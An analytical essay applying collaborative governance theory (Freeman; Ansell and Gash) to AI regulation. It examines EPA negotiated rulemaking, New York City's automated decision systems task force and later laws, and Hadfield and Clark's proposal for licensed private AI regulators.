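# Collaborative governance theory applied to AI regulation and public-sector AI

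## Freeman's theory of collaboration between agencies and private parties

In collaborative governance, public agencies make or carry out public policy together with stakeholders outside government, meaning any people or organisations that a decision affects or that have an interest in it. Jody Freeman, an American scholar of administrative law, gave the idea its main legal statement in 1997. Chris Ansell and Alison Gash built on that work in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), where they defined the term more generally, as public agencies directly engaging non-state stakeholders in collective decisions. Although neither work was about AI, both are relevant to it now because governments face proposals to share the work of regulating AI with private bodies, including private regulators that AI companies would hire and government would license.

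### How an American agency regulates

Congress usually writes a regulatory statute in general terms and leaves the detail to an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or contrary to law. The agency then applies the rule to particular firms, often by writing permits, and enforces it with inspections and penalties.

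Under command-and-control regulation, government writes detailed requirements and punishes breaches. Under self-regulation, firms or their trade associations write and enforce their own standards. Collaboration differs from both because private parties help make decisions and the agency stays involved.

Nobody elects agency officials, so their power needs some other justification, usually called legitimacy. Legitimacy is the grounds on which people subject to a decision should accept it, or do accept it, as rightly made. Whether people should accept a decision and whether they do can differ, which matters a good deal for the evidence below. David Arkush traces worries about agency legitimacy to the risk that agency decisions will seem to violate one of three ideals: the rule of law, sound policy and democracy. Accountability is a narrower idea, the duty to explain one's conduct to someone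 who can judge it and impose consequences. Agencies owe that duty mainly to Congress, the president and the courts.

American courts at first oversaw agencies by keeping them within the limits of their statutes. The legal scholar Richard Stewart called this the traditional model. He also described a later model, interest representation, in which an agency decides fairly if it hears the competing interests, and courts check that it has. Freeman's theory starts from dissatisfaction with interest representation.

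### The diagnosis and the five features

Freeman (1997), in *Collaborative Governance in the Administrative State*, argued that most efforts to reform regulation try to limit agency discretion, although the most serious weaknesses of rulemaking, implementation and enforcement lie elsewhere. Freeman thought reformers made this mistake partly because interest representation strongly influenced their thinking, and partly because administrative law lacked an alternative model.

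A company that comments on a proposed rule is also building a record for a possible lawsuit, so it has reason to overstate its costs, flood the agency with documents and keep quiet about cheap fixes. Practitioners in the 1980s complained that parties took extreme positions, submitted piles of irrelevant evidence and used information to gain an advantage. More judicial review does not solve this problem and may well make it worse.

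Of the five features of Freeman's alternative, problem-solving addresses this complaint most directly. The parties pool what they know to fix a problem, such as leaking valves at a chemical plant, whereas the ordinary process rewards them for defending a position.

The second feature is that solutions are provisional, so the parties revise a rule as results come in. Ordinary rulemaking discourages this because an agency that has spent years on a rule and then defended it in court is reluctant to reopen it.

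Broad participation means that the people affected by a decision take part, not only trade associations with lawyers. Freeman also wanted public and private parties to share responsibility. For example, a firm or a community group might do some of the monitoring and be accountable for doing it properly. Finally, the theory keeps collaboration from becoming self-regulation by requiring a flexible, engaged agency that convenes the parties and adapts its own role to the problem.

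The features depend on one another. When few parties participate, making a rule provisional encourages the regulated firm to renegotiate it in private. Sharing responsibility with private parties amounts to almost no regulation if the agency is disengaged.

### Four cases that fell short

Freeman tested the model on four case studies, two of negotiated rulemaking and two of the EPA's Project XL programme. She concluded that both processes contain elements of collaboration but neither reaches the ideal.

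Negotiated rulemaking adds a stage before the ordinary procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* traces it to dissatisfaction with a process that some saw as formal, complex and adversarial. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can appoint a convenor to identify the interests that a rule would significantly affect. If a committee can adequately represent those interests, the agency publicly announces the committee and takes applications for membership. The Act caps committees at 25 members unless the agency finds that it needs more. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) describes how firms, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff then meet in public and try to agree on a draft. Consensus means unanimity unless the members unanimously choose a looser definition. The agency typically publishes the agreed draft as its proposed rule,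 followed by the usual notice and comment.

One of Freeman's two negotiations took place at EPA and the other at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. For the article, Freeman also interviewed the lawyer who had represented the Chemical Manufacturers Association in EPA's talks on equipment leaks (fugitive emissions from industrial plant). All the participants whom researchers later interviewed said the committee in those talks had resolved every issue before it, but some of the negotiating parties then went to court over a section of the rule that the committee had never discussed. Caldart (1998) reviewed OSHA's use of negotiation and judged that traditional rulemaking could have produced equal or better results.

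Of the five features, negotiated rulemaking is weakest on provisional solutions. EPA's committees formally stopped work once the agency proposed the rule, because a budget rider barred the agency from funding outside participants after that point. The participants had learned to solve the problem together, but they disbanded before anyone knew whether the solution worked. They shared responsibility with the agency only for drafting the rule, and the agency applied and enforced it alone.

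Under Project XL (for "eXcellence and Leadership"), EPA offered a company relief from particular requirements at a single site if the company committed to better environmental results than full compliance would have brought. The Clinton administration planned 50 demonstration projects. Each sponsor had to involve local stakeholders, but EPA let the sponsor design the process. An EPA review of four early projects found that Intel and Merck made decisions by consensus with stakeholders, while HADCO and Weyerhaeuser consulted the public and shared information.

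Project XL comes closer to Freeman's ideal than negotiated rulemaking does on flexibility and provisional solutions, because each site agreement is designed as an experiment. Its weak point is participation. A company that wants relief from a rule has an interest in who takes part in the negotiations and whether they can refuse an agreement. Under the consultation model, outside participants could not refuse, so it is hard to say that they shared responsibility for the outcome with the company and the agency.

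### Accountability without a single overseer

Voters cannot remove private parties that help to make and run policy, and Congress cannot cut their budgets. The 1997 article called for experiments with non-traditional sources of accountability, and Freeman (2000) developed this idea in *The Private Role in Public Governance*. Freeman argued that private bodies already set standards, deliver services and monitor compliance throughout American government. Agencies therefore do not hold all the power, and governance is better understood as a set of negotiated relationships between public and private actors.

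Freeman proposed "aggregate" accountability, a mix of formal and informal checks from government supervision, independent third parties and the regulated organisations themselves. No single check has to be sufficient, and on this view it makes little sense to ask whether one overseer controls each actor. Contracts can supply some of the checks, because a contract gives a party a right to performance and a remedy if the other party fails to perform.

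Hospital accreditation, one of the article's examples, shows how the parts fit together. A hospital must meet federal conditions of participation to receive payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. It can show that it meets them by earning accreditation from a private body. The accreditor inspects the hospital, government inspectors re-survey a sample of accredited hospitals, patients can sue for negligence, and doctors answer to their own profession. If any one of these checks were removed, the others would still provide some accountability.

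Freeman's concept helps a designer find sources of accountability, but it doesn't specify how much accountability a given arrangement needs. The total is also hard to judge, because checks add up only if they can fail independently. If the accreditor, the government inspector and the court all depend on records that the hospital keeps, one set of bad records defeats all three checks. Having many partial overseers also doesn't guarantee that any of them will act, since each can reasonably assume that another is handling the problem.

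Other critics objected to negotiation in principle. The legal scholar William Funk argued that it puts agreement among the parties above the law, the facts and the public interest, and that one early negotiated rule, on wood-burning stoves, was illegal. Defenders replied that a negotiated rule still goes through notice and comment, and that courts give it no extra deference.

### Time and lawsuits

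Coglianese tested proponents' claims that negotiated rulemaking would produce faster rules and fewer lawsuits. The study covered 35 negotiated rulemakings across all federal agencies over thirteen years, with closer attention to EPA because it had used the procedure most. EPA's negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days, about three months less than the 1,108 days for its conventional rules. But parties challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court (50%), compared with 26% of EPA's rules generally and 35% of its major ones.

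Philip Harter, one of the procedure's originators, disputed nearly all of this. He argued mainly that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates, and had counted a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, which took nearly seven years, even though EPA had abandoned that negotiation. Harter calculated that, with those corrections, negotiation cut EPA's rulemaking time by about 32%. He also maintained that no court had ever conducted a substantive review of a rule that implemented a committee's consensus where the parties had agreed not to sue. Coglianese replied at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

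Coglianese seems to have the better argument about the farmworker rule. An agency deciding whether to negotiate has to consider the chance that talks will collapse, and leaving out failed talks makes negotiation look safer than it is. Harter's point about lawsuits is stronger. A challenge to something the committee never discussed, as with equipment leaks, is weak evidence about whether negotiation works. The sample is also tiny. At the 35% rate for major rules, about four of twelve rules would be challenged anyway, so the finding rests on roughly two extra lawsuits. It refutes the claim that negotiation had nearly eliminated litigation, but it doesn't show that negotiation causes litigation.

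### What the participants thought

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, objected that time and litigation were the wrong things to measure because, on their reading, the early proponents of regulatory negotiation cared most about better and more acceptable rules. They drew on interviews that Laura Langbein, a policy scholar, and Cornelius Kerwin had conducted with 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and 51 participants in six conventional ones. The interviewers asked both groups the same questions about a rule each respondent had worked on, then compared the answers. They did not ask anyone to compare the two procedures.

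| Measure (Freeman and Langbein) | Conventional rules | Negotiated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the process, from −5 to +5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Average net benefit to respondent's organisation, from −10 to +10 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| Answers reporting that the respondent learned nothing new | 19% | 0% |
| Respondents who saw a party with disproportionate influence | 44% | 48% |
| Respondents who said someone was missing who should have been there | 48% | 34% |
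| Average share of available resources spent on taking part | 14% | 26% |

The gap in satisfaction remained when Freeman and Langbein controlled for affiliation, the complexity of the rule, and the respondent's view of its efficiency and net benefits. In this regression on 121 respondents, those in negotiated rulemakings rated the process about 2.5 points higher than the others did. Freeman and Langbein concluded that the procedure itself, and not just a favourable result, made people more willing to accept the rule. They called this the legitimacy benefit and urged agencies to negotiate more often.

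This comparison is better evidence than the earlier case studies, but it has important weaknesses. EPA chose which rules to negotiate, so the two groups may differ in ways that no control captures, and Freeman and Langbein recommended an experiment with random assignment. The negotiated group included EPA staff while the conventional group did not, which makes the raw averages harder to compare. EPA also paid for the comparative phase of the research.

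The benefits were also uneven. In the negotiations, 41% of environmental representatives and 33% of small businesses said they had minor or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business participants. Freeman and Langbein point out that conventional rulemaking showed a similar disparity. That is a fair defence of negotiation against the alternative, but negotiation still fell short of Freeman's ideal of broad participation.

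### People who were not in the room

Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as the acceptability of a rule to those involved in developing it, and the study found a gain in legitimacy by that definition. But most people who live with an environmental rule had no part in writing it, and a regulator ultimately needs their acceptance.

Participants rated negotiated rules as much better for their own organisations, but these ratings don't show whether the parties found solutions that left everyone better off or moved costs onto people who had no seat in the talks. Respondents who thought an interest was missing most often named environmental groups (local ones more than national ones), then small business and unions. No committee had a member who represented ordinary consumers, unless one counts the agency.

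Coglianese suggested that participants rated the process highly because they had put so much work into it. Freeman and Langbein answered that the psychological cause does not matter as long as the acceptance is real. That may be right for participants, but if their acceptance comes from the effort they put in, people who spent no time in the negotiation lack that reason to accept the outcome. Freeman and Langbein also cite research showing that people who see a procedure as fair tend to see its outcome as fair, but only if they took part.

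They concede much of this. They write that a process cannot be legitimate if outsiders believe insiders gained at their expense, and that they knew of no study measuring what outsiders thought. They respond that the interviews turned up no sign of skewed outcomes and that agencies remain answerable to elected politicians. But the interviews were with insiders. Outsiders' actual protection comes from public notice, comment and judicial review, which are part of the older interest-representation system that Freeman had set out to move beyond.

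Rossi (1997) argued in *Participation Run Amok* that letting more people take part in agency decisions can defeat its own purpose. He examined citizen suits, environmental impact statements and laws that force multi-member agencies to meet in public. He concluded that mass participation can damage deliberation, and that putting less emphasis on participation might make agencies more democratic. In his account, the damage is worst for civic republican theories, which justify agency decisions by the quality of the reasoning behind them.

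The interview data give Rossi some support. Participants rated negotiations markedly lower as the number of issues and sides grew relative to the number of people interviewed. Although committees met in public, much of the bargaining happened in informal talks outside the committee, and more than nine in ten participants said that results of such talks ended up in the rule. Participants often settled disputes in these private talks, which an outsider who attended every public session would have missed.

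## Ansell and Gash's model and its use on public-sector AI

Freeman described what good collaboration between an agency and private parties would look like. In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, Ansell and Gash asked a more practical question: under what conditions will people who disagree, and may distrust one another, collaborate at all? They wanted an answer that would hold for schools, policing, public health and river management as well as regulation, so they needed a definition strict enough to make the cases comparable. A forum counts as collaborative governance if it meets six criteria:

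1. A public agency or institution starts it.
2. The participants include people or organisations outside the state.
3. Those participants help to make decisions, and the agency does not merely consult them.
4. The forum has a formal organisation and meets collectively.
5. It aims to decide by consensus, even if it does not always reach one.
6. Its subject is public policy or public management.

The third criterion excludes the most. Surveys and focus groups fail it because information flows one way and stakeholders never talk to each other. An advisory committee passes only if its advice is closely connected to the decision, and Ansell and Gash observe that many committees are far removed from any decision. The agency can still make the final decision, as EPA did in negotiated rulemaking. The fourth criterion excludes ordinary lobbying, in which agencies and interest groups influence each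 other informally.

Ansell and Gash contrast collaboration with two other ways of making policy. Under adversarialism, interest groups fight and the winner takes all. Under managerialism, an agency's experts decide alone, perhaps after asking for others' views.

### How they built the model

Ansell and Gash searched journals in many fields and assembled 137 cases. They first planned to code the cases and analyse them statistically. The coding failed because researchers had no common vocabulary, and because a study written for one purpose often left out facts that the coders needed. They switched to a method they called "successive approximation", drafting a model from 32 studies, including many of the best-known theoretical works, and then testing and revising it against randomly selected batches of 30, 33 and 42. Towards the end they disagreed about some of the relationships and used the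 last batch to settle their disagreements.

Ansell and Gash kept revising the model between batches, so no batch tested the finished version. They admit to "a large element of art" and offer the model as a hypothesis for others to test. The model is also not an independent check on the American debate about negotiated rulemaking, because the first batch included Freeman's 1997 article and the second included Coglianese's study.

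Ansell and Gash read only English-language work, so American cases are overrepresented, and many of the cases are disputes over natural resources. More seriously, very few of the studies measured whether policy improved. Most measured process outcomes, such as whether the parties bargained in good faith, reached agreement or felt satisfied. Ansell and Gash therefore say they cannot tell from their cases whether collaboration works better than adversarial or managerial government. Freeman and Langbein's interviews did have a comparison group.

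### The four parts

The model has four parts: starting conditions, institutional design, leadership and the collaborative process. The starting conditions are the balance of power, resources and knowledge among stakeholders, their incentives to take part, and their history of conflict or cooperation. Institutional design covers who may join, whether the forum is the only place to get a decision, how clear the ground rules are, and how openly the forum works. Leaders bring stakeholders together, keep them talking and protect the rules.

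These three parts all affect the process, which Ansell and Gash draw as a cycle. Face-to-face dialogue builds trust by letting people correct their mistaken views of their opponents. With some trust, a party can commit to the process, which means believing that honest bargaining is the best way to get what it wants. A property developer, for example, may believe this for entirely selfish reasons. The parties can then work towards a shared understanding of the problem and of what they can achieve together. Small wins, such as an agreed set of facts, give them a reason to continue, and the cycle starts again with more trust than before. The cycle can also reduce trust, because dialogue sometimes confirms people's worst opinions of each other.

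### When to collaborate, and when not to

Ansell and Gash condensed their findings into ten propositions, the first of which concerns unequal power. If important stakeholders lack the organisation, expertise or time to take part meaningfully, stronger parties can manipulate the process, so collaboration needs a strategy to empower and represent the weaker ones. In one case, Ontario's government tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively, but firms thwarted the effort by using informal channels to reach senior officials.

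Propositions 2 and 3 concern alternative venues. A party that expects to win in court or in the legislature has little reason to compromise, so where such venues exist, collaboration works only if the parties believe they depend heavily on each other. If they depend on each other only because the forum is the sole route to a decision, its sponsors must persuade courts, legislators and executives in advance to respect its decisions. In Nevada, successful talks over a threatened tortoise followed a court's refusal to overturn the animal's emergency listing as an endangered species, after which opponents of the listing could no longer hope to win by suing.

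Under proposition 4, collaboration between parties with a history of antagonism is likely to fail unless they depend heavily on each other or someone takes active steps to repair trust. A deadlock that costs both sides money can be a good reason to talk. Under propositions 7 and 10, if the history is very bad, the organisers should probably not begin unless they can both budget time for building trust and foresee some small wins.

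When conflict is high but power is roughly equal and everyone has a reason to attend, a neutral mediator can be enough to lead the forum (proposition 5). When power is unequal or incentives to attend are weak, the forum does better with an "organic" leader, a stakeholder whom the others already respect (proposition 6), though such leaders are not always available. The two roles also conflict, since a leader who helps the weaker side may stop looking neutral. The remaining propositions are that a legal mandate does not remove the need for real commitment (8), and that collaboration suits problems that require continuing cooperation (9).

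This advice is sensible but hard to test. Ansell and Gash give no measure of how much interdependence is enough, and they point out that the process itself changes both trust and interdependence. After a failure, an analyst can nearly always conclude there was too little trust or too little interdependence.

### Wider definitions and a case database

Kirk Emerson, Tina Nabatchi and Stephen Balogh proposed a broader definition in *An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance* (2012). They defined collaborative governance as the processes and structures of policymaking and management that engage people constructively across the boundaries of agencies, levels of government, or the public, private and civic spheres, for a public purpose that they could not otherwise achieve. This would include two agencies working together or a partnership started by a charity, neither of which meets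 the 2008 criteria. The broader definition covers more of what governments do, but it puts very different arrangements in one category.

Ansell later worked with a broad definition. In 2020, Douglas, Ansell and colleagues introduced a public database in *Understanding Collaboration* that accepts even cases involving only government bodies or only private ones. Researchers who knew a case well scored it on a standard questionnaire, described it in words and rated their confidence in each part. Of the first 44 cases, 12 came from the Netherlands and 11 from the United States, and 19 concerned the environment.

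The database partly achieves the systematic coding that Ansell and Gash had been unable to do. It also shows that, twelve years after the original article, the specialists who contributed cases still knew much more about how collaborations began than about what they achieved or who was accountable for them. Half of the contributors were highly confident about their case's starting conditions, but confidence was lowest for outputs and outcomes. They answered "don't know" to about a tenth of the questions, most often in the sections on accountability and outputs.

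### A Korean study with AI in view

*Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (Cheong, 2024), a University of Washington dissertation, uses the 2008 model to study the regulation of online news and web comics in South Korea and draws lessons for AI. In both industries, boards that span several platforms make and apply common rules with government support. The two industries are useful to compare because the same two companies, Naver and Kakao, host most of the material in both, but get on well with comic artists and badly with news organisations. Cheong interviewed 15 creators, platform executives, board members and officials, and found that trust within the industry and acceptance by courts and government mattered more than good institutional design.

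The sample is small, and Cheong, a former official in the ministry that oversees both industries, recruited partly through personal contacts. The study concerns content moderation, so its lessons apply to AI only by analogy. Cheong's most useful conclusion is that organisers should calibrate participation rather than maximise it, because shared responsibility can diffuse accountability, since each party can blame the others if a decision goes wrong. Freeman's aggregate accountability relies on the opposite effect, in which several partial checks add up to an adequate one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether each party has a specific duty that somebody can enforce.

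### New York City's task force

New York City tried something close to collaborative governance for its own algorithms. In August 2017 James Vacca, chair of the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that publication would create security risks and let people game the systems. The council then dropped every disclosure requirement and kept only a task force, as Richardson recounts in *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical history by advocates and researchers. Under the resulting law, Local Law 49, the task force was to make recommendations on six subjects, including how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could detect discrimination.

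The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had three co-chairs and 17 members, all appointed by Mayor Bill de Blasio. The co-chairs and six of the members were city officials. The other eleven came from universities, civil-rights and justice groups, and the technology industry. The group met formally more than a dozen times and sought consensus, so it clearly satisfies five of Ansell and Gash's criteria. The third is doubtful, because the law said that nobody had to follow the task force's recommendations. The task force fits Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh's definition more easily.

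The task force's report does not use Ansell and Gash's model, so tracing the group's troubles to the model's variables is an interpretation made in hindsight.

**Unequal knowledge.** In April 2019, nearly a year after the appointments, the co-chairs told the City Council that the task force had not reviewed any of the city's own systems, despite repeated requests from outside members. They also said the city did not plan to list the systems it used. Members eventually saw four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, after the city settled on a procedure for legal review. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), critics said the group never got basic information about the systems in use. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a city spokesperson pointed to the four examples.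 Both accounts can be true, since members could have seen these examples without getting an overview of the city's systems.

Task force members could miss systems such as the machine-learning model used by another department, the Administration for Children's Services. The agency, which had a seat on the task force, began using the model in May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the members. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model ranks child-protection investigations by the likelihood of severe harm and helps staff choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 a year for extra review. Proposition 1 called for giving outside members the means to examine such systems, but Local Law 49 allowed the city to withhold proprietary and law-enforcement information.

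Both sides had weak incentives to collaborate. Once the council had dropped the disclosure requirement, agencies could keep using their systems whatever the task force concluded. Outside members had other venues and used them. One told the council that the city was reluctant to share information and asked the council for help. The AI Now Institute, a research centre whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, published its own chart of known systems. The case therefore meets the conditions of proposition 2, since each side had alternatives and neither needed the other's agreement very much.

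The task force began with a history of conflict and had no small wins. Advocates had spent part of 2017 fighting the police department over a surveillance technology bill. The task force then spent its first autumn and winter mainly on defining an automated decision system. The statutory wording arguably covered a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members wanted to keep it broad to cover every important tool, others thought a broad definition would make any recommendation unworkable, and they never agreed on an alternative. Examining one real system together would have been an obvious small win and might have made the argument about definitions less abstract.

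**Leadership.** All three co-chairs worked for the city, which held the information, though one had previously worked for civil-rights organisations. Proposition 6 suggests that a group this unequal needed a leader both sides already trusted. Even such a leader probably could not have obtained the police department's records without legal power to demand them.

The task force's November 2019 report recommended a central body to guide agencies, decide which systems deserved most attention, answer public questions and develop tests for unequal impact. Members disagreed about whether this body should have enforcement powers, so the report includes only functions that everyone could accept. The task force acknowledged that it had sometimes chosen more general recommendations over more specific ones to reach consensus. Ansell and Gash note the criticism that consensus rules produce the least that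 everyone can agree on. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, Whittaker said the report "could have been written without a task force convened". The city's spokesperson told MuckRock that it reflected "an overwhelming consensus". The group reached consensus largely by leaving out what divided it, so agreement is a poor measure of whether a collaboration succeeded.

The model fits this case well, but it has so many variables that some will look unfavourable in any failure, and one case cannot show which of them mattered most. The best-supported explanation is the lack of information, because the city later solved much of that problem by law.

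### What the city did next

A week after the report came out, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report their algorithmic tools every year. It became Local Law 35 of 2021. Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022 and 86 for 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, though the rise may reflect fuller reporting as well as greater use. The law also gave the city a workable definition. As the office summarizes it, a tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits or safety. An ordinary reporting requirement thus produced an inventory after 18 months of discussion had failed to do so. The inventory has gaps, since agencies report on themselves and 39 of the 58 that took part for 2025 listed no tools.

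Responsibility for acting on the task force's advice was less firmly assigned, as Cheong's warning would suggest. The law dissolved the group 60 days after it reported, so no member had a duty to follow up. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, but the next mayor, Eric Adams, cut it in 2022 and moved its duties to the technology office, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). Adams's administration published an AI plan with 37 goals in 2023. A spokesperson later said the city had "addressed" 35 of them but did not make clear which it had completed.

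In November 2025 the council unanimously passed three bills, together called the GUARD Act. They create an independent office to audit and regulate agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, set citywide standards for fairness testing and privacy, and require the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). The office is much closer to the enforcement body that some task force members had wanted. It is also closer to conventional oversight than to collaboration, because it would engage the public but outsiders would not share in its decisions. A lawyer at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council that the bills lacked specific audit criteria. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, reported that the city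 had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

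## Private regulators for AI, tested for legitimacy and accountability

New York City eventually gave a public office the job of checking its algorithms. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that public offices can develop the tools they would need to oversee the whole AI industry. They propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and audit. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They first released the proposal in 2019, building on a model from Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*.

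### Two deficits

The proposal responds to two faults in current AI regulation. One, the "technical deficit," is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a general requirement into something an engineer can test. Canada's toy safety rules contain a testable requirement for dolls. A doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds. Regulators have no comparable test for whether an AI system is "fair," partly because statisticians measure fairness in many ways and no system can satisfy all of them.

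Governments usually leave such details to standard-setting bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Hadfield and Clark argue that this produces a "democratic deficit", because unaccountable private bodies end up making political choices. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public also can't read the standards for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's fourteen AI standards, under a licence that barred them from sharing copies. Private engineers could reasonably write safety standards for steam boilers in the 1830s, since everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination by an AI system, and legislatures and courts normally settle such disagreements.

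Hadfield and Clark argue that opening the committees to more people would not be enough, because they think private bodies should not settle these questions however widely they consult. They also think it unreasonable to expect consensus on such questions. They disagree here with the theories of collaboration, since Freeman wanted affected people to share in decisions and Ansell and Gash's definition requires a forum to aim for consensus.

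### How a regulatory market would work

The government first sets outcomes, which can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. For-profit and non-profit organisations that want to become private regulators then apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcomes. Every company in the regulated field must hire a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. The regulator's authority comes partly from the contract and partly from government.

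Government then audits the results. It could, for example, compare the accident records of cars under different regulators, and suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of any regulator whose results were poor. Because every regulator has to achieve the same outcome, they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark want this competition mainly because it would attract investment. For example, a private bank regulator might build machine-learning tools that automatically sample a bank's transactions, which Hadfield and Clark don't expect the public sector to develop itself.

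Their most detailed example is an imaginary global market for checking that facial-recognition systems work similarly well for different demographic groups. Seven regulators offer three methods, and three countries decide which to trust.

| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit whether the training data represent the population | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
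| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on samples of the system's results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask panels of people, like juries, whether test cases show fair treatment | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. One that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, although the statistical targets may differ between countries. A company that prefers Regulator 7 must either stay out of Japan or hire a second regulator, such as Regulator 6, to sell there. Companies therefore deal with one or two sets of requirements instead of three, and the countries don't have to agree on a common standard.

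The example also suggests how the market could narrow the choice of methods. Any company that wants to sell everywhere has a reason to pick Regulators 4 to 6, whether or not statistical testing is the best way to detect unfairness. Hadfield and Clark recognise that a company using Regulator 7 might lobby Japan to accept it. They also see a benefit in poorer countries being able to rely on richer countries' vetting. That would save money, but the poorer countries would be accepting another government's judgement about which methods work.

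### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Hadfield and Clark argue that delegating to private regulators is legitimate because public officials decide the goals and the regulators only find the means. Their argument is closer to Stewart's traditional model, which keeps agencies within limits set by the legislature, than to Freeman's theory. It does not require affected people to take part, provided that someone accountable to them chose the goal.

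The argument works well when the outcome is precise. If a government sets a maximum accident rate, it has decided how much danger the public should accept, and the remaining questions are largely technical. But one of the principles Hadfield and Clark suggest is a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents, and whoever decides what is reasonable makes the political choice. A vaguer outcome leaves more of that choice to the private regulator.

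Their example of testing advanced AI models for help with biological weapons shows the difficulty. Government would license testing companies whose work gave "high confidence" that non-state attackers could not get dangerous help from a model. An expert group within the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence and refine the standard over time. A public agency would therefore still make the decision, although the arrangement resembles what Ansell and Gash call managerialism.

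The agency would also find it hard to observe the outcome. A year without a biological attack is very weak evidence of the quality of anyone's tests, so the experts would have to judge the testing companies' methods. Judging them well requires much of the technical knowledge that government lacks, and that lack was the reason for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to recruit technical experts, though they think the scheme might reduce the problem.

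### Contracts in place of a forum

Hadfield and Clark place their scheme within two bodies of theory. "New governance" covers alternatives to command-and-control regulation, such as setting goals without prescribing methods, or making firms plan how to manage their own risks. Regulatory intermediary theory, which they take from Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, concerns third parties, such as auditors and certifiers, that stand between a regulator and the firms it regulates. They do not present the scheme as collaborative governance, so comparing it with Freeman's and Ansell and Gash's work applies a standard that Hadfield and Clark did not set for themselves.

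Of Freeman's five features, the scheme best matches provisional solutions and shared responsibility. Regulators could change their methods without waiting for new legislation, and private organisations would write rules, monitor compliance and enforce the rules under licence. The scheme also needs an active agency, but its role is to license and audit, while Freeman's agency brings the parties together. The match with problem-solving is mixed. Engineers who understand AI could leave the companies to start regulatory firms and bring their knowledge with them, but nothing requires a company, its critics and the people its system affects to pool what they know.

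The scheme's main weakness is that it doesn't guarantee broad participation. People misidentified by a facial-recognition system have no say in which regulator the company hires or what that regulator requires. Some regulators might choose to involve the public, as Regulator 7 does with its panels. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a drone regulator lets people report suspicious behaviour. But these are optional features of a service that companies buy, and a company may well see them as an added cost.

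A regulatory market meets three of Ansell and Gash's six criteria, since government creates the market, organisations outside the state take part, and the subject is public policy. It partly meets the requirement that participants help to make decisions, because private regulators do so but the affected public does not. It has no collective forum, as each company negotiates separately with its regulator. It also fails the requirement that decisions aim at consensus, because a company that dislikes its regulator's demands can hire another regulator and does not have to persuade anyone who disagrees with it. A regulatory market is therefore not collaborative governance by Ansell and Gash's 2008 definition, although it could fit the broader definition that Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh proposed.

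By contrast, the Harvard Law Review's *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) would give all stakeholders a seat, which directly addresses the exclusion of affected people. But a seat alone may not give them influence. The outside members of New York's task force had little information and no power over the outcome. Hadfield and Clark's doubts about consensus also apply to a forum that tries to settle every question about AI.

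The two proposals could plausibly be combined. A forum that included affected people could help set the outcomes, such as how far a system's error rates may differ between groups, and licensed regulators could compete over how to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark's scheme allows this because it leaves ordinary public processes to set the outcomes.

### Companies that choose their own checkers

Under a regulatory market, an AI company answers to its private regulator, which can inspect and fine it. The regulator answers to the government, which can revoke its licence. But the regulator also answers to the company, which can switch to another regulator, probably faster than the government can act. Members of the public are not parties to the contract between the company and its regulator, so they would have to act through government or the courts. Only the company and the regulator would hold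 the enforceable rights that Freeman valued in contracts, unless legislation extended them to other people.

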